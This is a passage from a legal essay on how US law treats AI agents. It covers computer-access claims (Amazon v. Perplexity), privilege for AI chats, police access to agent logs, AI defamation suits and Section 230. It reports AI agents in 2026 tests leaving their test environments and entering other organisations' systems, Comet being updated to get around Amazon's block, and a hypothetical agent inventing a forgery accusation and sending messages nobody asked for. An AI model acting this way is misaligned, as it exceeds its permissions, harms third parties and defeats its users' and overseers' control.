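The same is true of the email. If the city regulated the email because it complained about the landlord, it would be restricting speech on a public question. If the city required all agents to log the emails they send, whatever their subject, the tenant's objection would be much weaker.

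A future case will likely depend on whether a person read the agent's words and made a decision before those words took effect. Suppose the agent tells the tenant that a repairer can come at four o'clock for $240 and waits for her answer. She is weighing information, so a state that banned the message would be restricting speech. If she has instead set the agent to book without asking, it may send the same time and price straight to the repairer's software, which confirms the visit and takes the money before anyone reads the message. The company's logs would record which of these happened.

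## Whether the user's permission and confidentiality extend to the agent

The tenant's agent logged in to her account on the landlord's website with her password and saw only what she could have seen herself, but the site's terms of use forbid automated visitors. The law could treat the agent as part of her, in which case she visited the site by an unusual method, or it could treat the agent's developer as the visitor, in which case she let in an outsider without the landlord's agreement. A similar choice arises when she confides in the agent, because secrets often lose their legal protection once an outsider hears them. American courts faced both problems in 2026, and they were more willing to treat the agent as part of the user when it entered a website than when the user confided in it.

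### How Comet shops on Amazon

The CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It now covers practically every computer on the internet, and a company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can sue. Congress passed the first version in 1984. A House committee compared the crime to breaking and entering, and saw a realistic threat in *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, cite this history to argue that the law shouldn't apply to a shopping assistant. They wrote in support of Perplexity for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations, including the maker of the Firefox browser.

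Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find an electric heater on Amazon. Her browser requests a page from Amazon, the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, the servers send back an instruction, and the browser makes the next request. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to McSherry and colleagues, the user's password stays on her computer, and Amazon recognises her by a cookie, an identifying code that it gave her browser when she logged in.

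Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Much of the dispute was about whether Comet disguised itself. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Comet's didn't reveal that an AI assistant was at work. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop passing Comet off as Google Chrome. By then, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon had blocked the assistant and Perplexity had released an update that got around the block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

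Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. In its complaint, Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity replied in a public post that Amazon didn't believe in people's right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", according to CX Dive.

In court, Perplexity stopped comparing the assistant to an employee and compared it instead to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It called the assistant "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. The change was sensible, because an employee is a person and can trespass. Amazon responded by quoting another of Perplexity's descriptions, that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". It argued that Safari only displays pages, whereas the assistant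 chooses its own steps, and that those steps are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct them.

### The user goes in, with help

In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, sided with Amazon, though she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction, which would have kept Comet out of those accounts while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that she thought Perplexity would suffer less than Amazon because people could still use Comet on other websites. The Ninth Circuit soon put her order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

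When the appeals court heard the case in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reported.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction, and Judge Smith's opinion rejected the idea that the user's permission passes to the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. However advanced the assistant is, Smith wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Restatement of Agency also treats computer programs as tools. This establishes only that the assistant can't violate the law by itself. A court still has to decide who used the assistant to access the computer.

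The court therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the assistant to get into Amazon's computers. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, as the Supreme Court had in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Perplexity may receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back, but the judges thought this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. In their view, the user entered them with the assistant's help. The California law may define access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who gains access or causes it, so the judges reached the same result under that law.

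The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in Amazon's civil suit because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, its customers might be guilty of helping the company, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI assistant.

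Amazon's evidence of harm didn't impress them either. Amazon had complained that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but the customers had chosen to use the assistant. Amazon's expert on security risks described only one that involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

### Whether permission passes to the company

The most awkward precedent for Perplexity was the same court's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook, with the users' consent. Power carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held that it violated the CFAA from that point. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and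 arrives at the bank with a shotgun. If the bank throws him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

Smith distinguished the case on the ground that the earlier court had focused on whether Power was authorized to access Facebook's computers and had assumed, without discussion, that it did access them. The distinction is real but weak, since Smith conceded that the earlier opinion implied Power had accessed them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the new ruling rests on the fact that the messages went to Amazon from the user's browser and never directly from Perplexity.

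*Power Ventures* therefore still stands. If a company enters a password-protected part of a website after the owner has told it to keep out, its users' consent is no defence. Perplexity won because the court thought the company hadn't gone in and so needed nobody's permission, not because its users' permission passed to it.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, Karr, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had offered the court a broader theory on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that a service has authorization when it opens, at a user's request, what she may open herself, because it "stands in the user's shoes." They also argued that under the CFAA only the user acts, not the service. The court adopted something like the second argument and did not take up the first, which matters a good deal for agents built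 differently from Comet.

McSherry and colleagues were mainly concerned about journalists and academics, who often study websites with automated tools. They cite a survey of 167 researchers which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or changed, with over half of those interviewed citing fear of a lawsuit. If a letter from a website's owner were enough to make such research a crime, the owner could choose who investigates the site. They add that websites could use the same power against password managers and against screen readers for people with visual impairments.

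These are strong reasons to read a criminal law narrowly, but much weaker reasons to make a shop serve every program its customers choose, and the court didn't require that. It ruled only on access under the two computer laws, based on the evidence it had when Amazon was seeking only a temporary order. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether on other facts Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

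### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Because the ruling depends heavily on what those servers do, better evidence about them could change the outcome.

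Amazon also began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin points out that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

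Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some force, because a delivery app that handles orders badly can hurt the restaurant, and Amazon complains that agents skip its personalised pages and ignore a customer's shopping history. But it depends on treating the agent as a separate business between the shop and the customer. Perplexity's users would say that they are the customers and the agent merely clicks for them.

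That answer can hurt the user, because if she is the one who accesses Amazon, she is also the one who breaks its rules. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a clear improvement on Chesney's. But the law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on the same page, asks whether Amazon could bring computer-access claims against Perplexity's users.

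A CFAA claim against a user would probably fail, because Amazon gave her the account. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, since he was entitled to that information, whatever his reasons for wanting it. A contract claim is more plausible, though few companies would sue a customer over one heater when they could close her account. If the tenant's account were closed, she might lose the place where she pays rent and reports repairs.

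### Agents that run on the company's computers

Because Muse and OpenAI's dots can browse from their companies' cloud computers, their developers can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most.

The developer could still argue that the user is the one acting. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit considered a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision kept in its building and customers operated from home. It held that the customer who pressed "record", not Cablevision, made the copy. Goldman teaches the case as an example of how hard it is to say who did something online. By the same reasoning, a user who sends her agent to a website has gone there herself, using a rented computer instead of her own.

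The Supreme Court was less generous in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas and assigned one to each subscriber who wanted to watch a broadcast, and nothing happened until the subscriber chose a programme. The Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, much as a cable company does. Both cases are about copyright, so neither settles what "access" means. But Aereo's subscribers at least chose the programme, whereas when a user asks her agent for a heater, the company's model chooses which pages to open. This isn't settled, but a cloud agent looks more like Power's website than Comet does, and its developer would probably need its own authorization.

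Two people could then buy the same heater with the same instruction, and only one purchase would involve an unlawful entry. That would be odd for users, but trespass law often works this way. Someone who guides a friend through a building enters it only if he walks in with her, not if he directs her by telephone.

Even a cloud agent could visit many web pages freely. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded that access "without authorization" doesn't apply to pages that anyone with a browser can open. The tenant's agent could therefore read the city's inspection records from any computer. McSherry and colleagues argue that most of Amazon's pages are also public in this sense, even when the visitor is logged in. The court that ruled for Perplexity didn't need to decide this.

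Her messages from the landlord are behind a password, so *hiQ* doesn't help. But the court in *Power Ventures* also held that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough for liability under the CFAA, and the judge in *Sandvig*, a case about research bots, later took a similar view. The landlord's general ban on automated visitors therefore probably wouldn't make her agent's login a federal offence. If he wrote to the developer to ban the agent, a cloud agent that came back would face more legal risk, while the Comet ruling could protect an agent in a browser on her laptop, at least in the western states.

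### Confiding in an AI system

The fact that Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity hardly mattered for computer access, but it could matter more than anything else for confidentiality, because the screenshots give the company information about the user's affairs.

*Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A client who shares them with an outsider usually loses the privilege. The *work-product doctrine* covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose, because its purpose is to keep the material from the other side. Showing a draft to the opponent waives the protection, but showing it to a friend normally doesn't.

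In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan considered both in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home. His lawyers argued the documents were privileged, partly because he had typed in information he had learned from the lawyers and had meant to discuss the results with them.

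Rakoff ruled against Heppner. Claude isn't a lawyer, and privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined. The exchanges with Claude weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect what users typed and disclose it to others, including the authorities. Giving the reports to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. They also weren't work product, because Heppner wrote them on his own initiative and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

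In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The company asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, arguing that she had given up any protection by putting her material into ChatGPT. Patti denied the request. Work product loses its protection only if it goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one, and he described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", even if people administer them.

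Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the facts. Warner represented herself, so her chats contained the thinking behind her case, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The rulings also concern different protections, since telling an outsider can destroy privilege without affecting work product. But the judges disagree about whether a person's own preparation for a case counts as work product when no lawyer has asked for it. Patti's position that it does is stronger in civil cases, because the federal rules protect documents prepared "by or for" a party, not just those a lawyer orders. Heppner's case was criminal, so that rule didn't apply.

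Rakoff's point about the privacy policy is too broad on its own, because it would also apply to email. Email companies store their customers' messages and sometimes have to hand them over, but courts don't usually conclude that an email to a lawyer is therefore not confidential. His point that no lawyer took part is stronger. A client who types worries into a word processor hasn't consulted anyone, and more capable software wouldn't make the file privileged.

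Whether calling the AI a tool helps the user also depends on the protection claimed. It helped Perplexity's users and Warner because a tool can't be an intruder or an eavesdropper. It doesn't help someone who claims attorney–client privilege, because that privilege requires communication with a lawyer, and a tool can't be one.

Agents make the problem larger because they create many records that aren't prepared for a lawsuit. Suppose the tenant sues her landlord over the cold. If she represents herself and asks her agent to draft her arguments, *Warner* suggests that the drafts are protected. But the landlord could probably demand the agent's log from the day the heating failed, including the step at which the agent invented the forged certificate, because the agent was acting to get the heating repaired, not to prepare a case.

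### A lawyer's helpers

A client doesn't lose attorney-client privilege because a lawyer's secretary, clerk or interpreter overhears the conversation. The leading case on how far this goes is *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The Second Circuit overturned the sentence. Judge Henry Friendly compared an accountant to an interpreter, since a lawyer may understand a client's complicated finances no better than a foreign language.

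Friendly limited the privilege to clients seeking the lawyer's advice. If a client wants the accountant's advice, or just wants her accounts done, there is no privilege. The same court applied this limit strictly in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), where a company's lawyer had questioned an investment banker about a deal. The conversations helped the lawyer advise the company, but they weren't privileged because the banker was supplying information rather than translating what the client had said.

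Rakoff mentioned *Kovel* in *Heppner*, writing that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a professional who assists a lawyer. Under that reasoning, privilege might cover a limited range of work by AI agents. If a tenant's lawyer tells her to have an agent sort two years of messages about the heating into a timeline for him, she has a fair claim to privilege. Her claim is stronger if the lawyer chose a service whose terms forbid the provider to read or reuse the material, because *Kovel* also requires confidentiality. But if she asks the agent whether she should sue and shows the lawyer its answer, the exchange isn't privileged under Friendly's rule, because she sought the agent's advice rather than the lawyer's.

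An agent may also just deliver a message. If she dictates a letter to her lawyer and the agent sends it, the agent is doing what a secretary or an email program does, and it would be odd to treat that as telling a stranger. But an agent that has read the correspondence may use it elsewhere, for instance by telling the councillor that her lawyer thinks the case is weak. Courts often forgive a leak that the client didn't authorize, but they are less forgiving if she was careless, and giving an agent both her legal correspondence and permission to write to anyone could look careless.

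### Police and the agent's logs

Privilege keeps a few kinds of material out of court. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how the government may obtain the rest. The police would normally need a warrant to search the tenant's laptop, but it is less clear that they need one for the record of her agent's work stored on the provider's servers.

The *third-party doctrine* is an obstacle to extending the user's confidentiality to the agent. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over his bank records because he had revealed his affairs to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the telephone numbers a person dials. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave an agent's user with very little Fourth Amendment protection, since she reveals nearly everything to the provider.

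Courts have not always let the government obtain private information without a warrant just because a third party holds it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages, even if the provider is able to look at them. The court compared email users to tenants, who keep their privacy at home even though handymen come in to fix the taps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of records showing where a person's mobile phone had been, although the phone company held them. It stressed how much such records reveal and that people can hardly avoid creating them.

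In the agent's log, the tenant's instructions and the email to the councillor resemble the messages in *Warshak*. The payment to the repairer resembles the bank records in *Miller*, and the police could ask her bank for it anyway. But the whole log shows hour by hour what she read, whom she wrote to, what she bought and what she was worried about, so it resembles the location records in *Carpenter*. She therefore has a good argument that the police need a warrant for all of it, though the comparison with *Carpenter* is weakened because using an agent is more of a choice than carrying a phone.

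*Heppner* doesn't weaken that argument much. The FBI had a warrant and took the documents from Heppner's home, so Rakoff had no reason to decide whether the FBI could have got them from Anthropic without one. Fourth Amendment rights can also cover communications that aren't privileged, such as a candid letter to a friend. The right belongs to the user, not the software, and it restrains only the government. It wouldn't stop the provider from reading the log, or a court from ordering her to give it to the landlord.

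## Who answers for an agent's false or unrequested acts

If the landlord sued over the review, the tenant and the company that built her agent could each argue that the First Amendment protects what the agent writes and that they aren't to blame for an accusation they knew nothing about. It seems too convenient to argue both. If either of them can claim the review as their own speech to fight a state ban, they should surely also have to answer for it when the landlord sues for libel.

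### Speakers who are excused

This symmetry argument is too simple, because American law often excuses people for their own false statements. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that got several facts wrong about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court threw out the award because he hadn't shown that the paper knew of the errors or was reckless about them. Tone (2026) explains in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the Court wanted to give speakers "breathing space", since fear of ruinous damages also discourages people from saying things that are true. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a state may let private people, unlike officials, recover damages from a speaker who was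 merely careless, but not from one who wasn't at fault.

So the tenant can consistently say that the review is hers and that she did nothing wrong. She would contradict herself only if she told the state that the review was her speech and then told the landlord that she never spoke.

But the fault rule works only if there is a person whose state of mind can be investigated. When a reporter writes a false story, its subject can try to prove that the reporter lied, because *Sullivan* protects honest mistakes but not lies. When an agent invents the story, there may be no person who lied or even could have. The developer would then have a speaker's protection without the usual risk of liability for lying, which makes this version of the symmetry argument much harder to answer.

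### When nobody had the required state of mind

The *Times* could have found the errors by checking the advertisement against its own news stories. The Supreme Court thought this showed carelessness at most, because a plaintiff has to prove what the people responsible for the publication knew, and having accurate stories on file doesn't prove that. An AI agent's log raises the same problem. It might show that the agent read a valid safety certificate and then wrote that the certificate was forged. If a human reviewer had done this, it would be strong evidence of a lie. It is weaker evidence against the company because, as with the *Times*'s stories, the information was in the company's records but nobody responsible had looked at it.

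How much this matters depends on whom the agent accuses. The landlord is probably a private person, so he would only need to show that the tenant or the company was careless. If the agent had written that the councillor took bribes, she would have to prove that a person knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it, and perhaps no one did.

Threats raise a similar difficulty. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She kept blocking him, and became so frightened that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove at least recklessness. The Court accepted that words can threaten a reader whatever their author was thinking, but worried that people would censor themselves if the author's state of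 mind didn't count. If the tenant's agent sent the landlord a message that he reasonably took as a threat, he would be just as frightened as if she had written it. The state probably couldn't convict her unless she had known of the risk and ignored it.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI systems to objective standards instead of looking for an intention. The law already has such standards for risky behaviour, including a duty to take reasonable care and a presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin think the right comparison is with a badly designed product, not a reckless journalist. They argue that *Sullivan* exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, which is not a reason to protect software because software can't be afraid.

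The company that makes the software can be held liable, however. Tone, who works for the free speech group FIRE, points out that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, can't read every sentence before publishing it, so a developer facing broad liability would have its models avoid whole subjects. Tone relies on *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after an encyclopedia of mushrooms led them to eat poisonous ones. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's paper and print were a product but its ideas weren't, and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

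*Winter* helps developers less than Tone suggests, because Putnam hadn't written or edited the encyclopedia, whereas a developer builds the system that writes the text. How much liability would harm free speech also depends on what the system is doing. Users would lose useful information if liability made a company refuse all questions about mushrooms, but they would be delayed only a few seconds if it made an agent ask before publishing an accusation of forgery. Ayres and Balkin's approach therefore seems more persuasive for agents that publish than for chatbots that answer questions. When the victim is a public official, though, a court could adopt their approach only by deciding that *Sullivan* doesn't apply. A developer that had convinced the court it was speaking through its agent would have a good argument that *Sullivan* does apply.

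### The defamation cases

The first American case to produce a judgment, *Walters v. OpenAI*, was weak. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and it wrongly told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within 90 minutes that this was false. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient alone, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026).

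The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. The judge also found that Walters had failed to prove fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to invent things. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it was, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

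Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is apt because a gossip can't escape liability just by sounding unsure. According to the ABA Journal, the judge credited OpenAI with leading the industry in reducing errors, but Goldman observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practices as reasonable. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs carried them.

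The ruling on disclaimers would help much less with an agent's public posts. Riehl had seen the warnings because he was the user, but people who read the tenant's review see only a tenant saying that her landlord forged a certificate.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI systems made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true. It assumed for the time being that AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged that anyone else read the statements, that Google acted with malice, or that he suffered damage. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

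Delaware courts let a case continue as long as success is possible, and Judge Adams applied that standard generously. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had generated statements that it had spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Adams wouldn't rule out that the system understood its own design and had described it accurately. Such output is very weak evidence, because a system that generates false criminal records can also generate false statements about itself.

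Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He had complained publicly about its earlier chatbot, Bard, since December 2023, and he wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or acted recklessly. Adams noted that there is hardly any case law on who those people are when an AI system writes the text, and he would not assume that they exclude the legal department, which received Starbuck's letters.

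People can be responsible for words they didn't write if they learn about them and leave them up. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written an insulting message about a woman on the wall of a tavern's men's room. Her husband phoned and asked the bartender to remove it, but the bartender said he was busy. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owners liable for leaving it there. The landlord could make the same argument if he complained to the tenant and she did nothing. But a later complaint doesn't show that anyone knew the accusation was false when the agent posted it. Giving notice helps a claimant more when a chatbot keeps repeating a falsehood than when an agent invents one once.

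Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the best claim. It sued Google in state court in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) after Google's AI told people that the state's attorney general had sued the company over hidden fees. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes that statement as false. If the court treats Wolf River as a private company, it will probably need to prove only negligence. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minneapolis sent an AI defamation case against Google, apparently Wolf River's, back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The plaintiff had claimed more than $24 million in damages, so it won't lose for the reason Walters did.

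James Keene is suing Google in Illinois over statements in its AI Overviews that he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and that Keene alleges in his amended complaint of 14 October that the false statements continued long after he told Google about them.

The German ruling against Google avoided much of the difficulty over fault. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat specific false claims about two publishers. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, because it stops the statement without punishing anyone for it. Google said it would appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*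 (2026). An American court might issue a similar order after a trial, but would be wary of issuing one before trial because it would be a prior restraint.

### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in the April 2025 shooting. Besides raising a free speech defence, OpenAI said that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

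If OpenAI relies on the user's right to receive information, its argument fails, because the user was the gunman and nobody has a right to receive help with a murder. Its better argument is that broad liability would make developers refuse other users' harmless questions. That is a reason to limit liability, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's conversation with the gunman was protected speech.

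OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known is also about fault. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. No AI developer is likely to concede that. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists by failing to remove them, because aiding a crime requires more than passivity. The widow can reply that ChatGPT wasn't passive, because it answered one particular man. A human coach would have known what the man was saying, but OpenAI's software could answer him without any employee reading the exchange.

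Under an objective standard, the court would instead consider whether a careful company would have built a system that detected the danger. It could rule for either side on that question without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

### Section 230 and whose words they are

Internet companies seldom need to argue about fault because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, usually protects them earlier in the case. Under this law, no provider or user of an online service may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The website that hosts the tenant's review therefore isn't liable for it, even if the landlord complains.

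A company whose model composed the review has a weaker claim to immunity under Section 230, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the company's system chose the words. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the immunity doesn't cover AI-generated content. Starbuck's lawyer takes the same position in Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot*. Companies don't seem eager to test the defense in court. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that nobody had yet invoked it in the lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers.

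The best argument for immunity is that a model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. This argument works if the agent copies a neighbour's review word for word or posts a libel that the tenant dictated, but not for the accusation about the forged certificate, because nobody else had made it.

The tenant might have a better claim to immunity than the company, because Section 230 protects users too. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had posted someone else's article online was immune as a user. The tenant could argue that the company supplied the accusation and that she only used its service. But that argument would undermine any claim that the words were her own speech. A court might also find her partly responsible for a review she had asked for.

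Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. Her mother sued, and a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The Supreme Court had just said in *Moody* that platforms express themselves by arranging posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech.

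This is the most successful form of the symmetry argument, but it is open to doubt. A newspaper expresses itself when it chooses which readers' letters to print, yet the readers still wrote the letters. Congress also passed Section 230 partly so that websites could choose what to remove without becoming liable for what they left up. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit took the broader view of the immunity and held that it covers a platform's algorithm for arranging users' posts.

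Which court is right hardly matters for text that an agent composes, since that text doesn't come from another provider. *Anderson* matters more when an agent selects other people's statements, for example by showing the tenant a false review of a repairer. A developer that called this selection its own expression would risk losing the immunity in the Third Circuit. The developer could still argue that it wasn't at fault.

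### Acts that nobody asked for

During tests in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were developing left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Masnick, in Techdirt, objects to calling these agents "rogue" because they were pursuing goals that people had given them. That is fair, but a person who sets a goal doesn't necessarily want an agent to use every possible means to achieve it. For example, a tenant who asks her agent to get her heating working hasn't asked it to break into the boiler manufacturer's computers.

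It is hard to say whose right could cover such an entry, since nobody meant to express anything by it and there was no willing reader. Agency law wouldn't help the developer, which hadn't authorised the entry and had no right to enter those systems itself. Tone, who argues for broad protection of AI output, accepts that the First Amendment may matter less when a lawsuit targets a system's actions rather than its words.

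People can be liable for acts that they didn't authorise and couldn't have claimed as an exercise of their own rights. For example, an employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash although she never wanted him to crash, and she can't claim that her own right to use the road made his driving lawful. Some gaps in liability remain, because the federal hacking law punishes only intentional access, and perhaps no person intended the agents' entry. The owner of a damaged system would probably have to show that the developer was careless in running the test.

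Unrequested messages are less clear-cut. The tenant might be glad that her agent had written to the councillor, and could adopt the email as her own. She would need to be more careful with the review, because agency law doesn't let a principal ratify only the convenient part of a single act. If she adopted the review for its accurate complaints about the heating, she might be adopting the forgery accusation too. If she adopted neither message, the people who wanted to read them would have the main remaining claims to protection.

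In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company that would give legal personhood to autonomously run firms, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Such a firm could give injured people someone to sue, if it had money or insurance. Its speech rights would be harder to explain, because the reasoning of *Citizens United* depends on the citizens behind a corporation, and there might be no citizen who chose what this firm said.

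## What derivative protection would mean for rules on agents

The landlord can sue over the review only after people have read it, so a legislature might prefer rules that stop AI agents from posting such reviews. It could require agents to identify themselves as software, limit how many messages they send, or bar them from certain subjects. It could also require agents to refuse illegal acts, require a person's approval for risky steps, or keep agents off the market until officials have tested them. Most of the laws and bills so far are about chatbots, though many would cover agents too.

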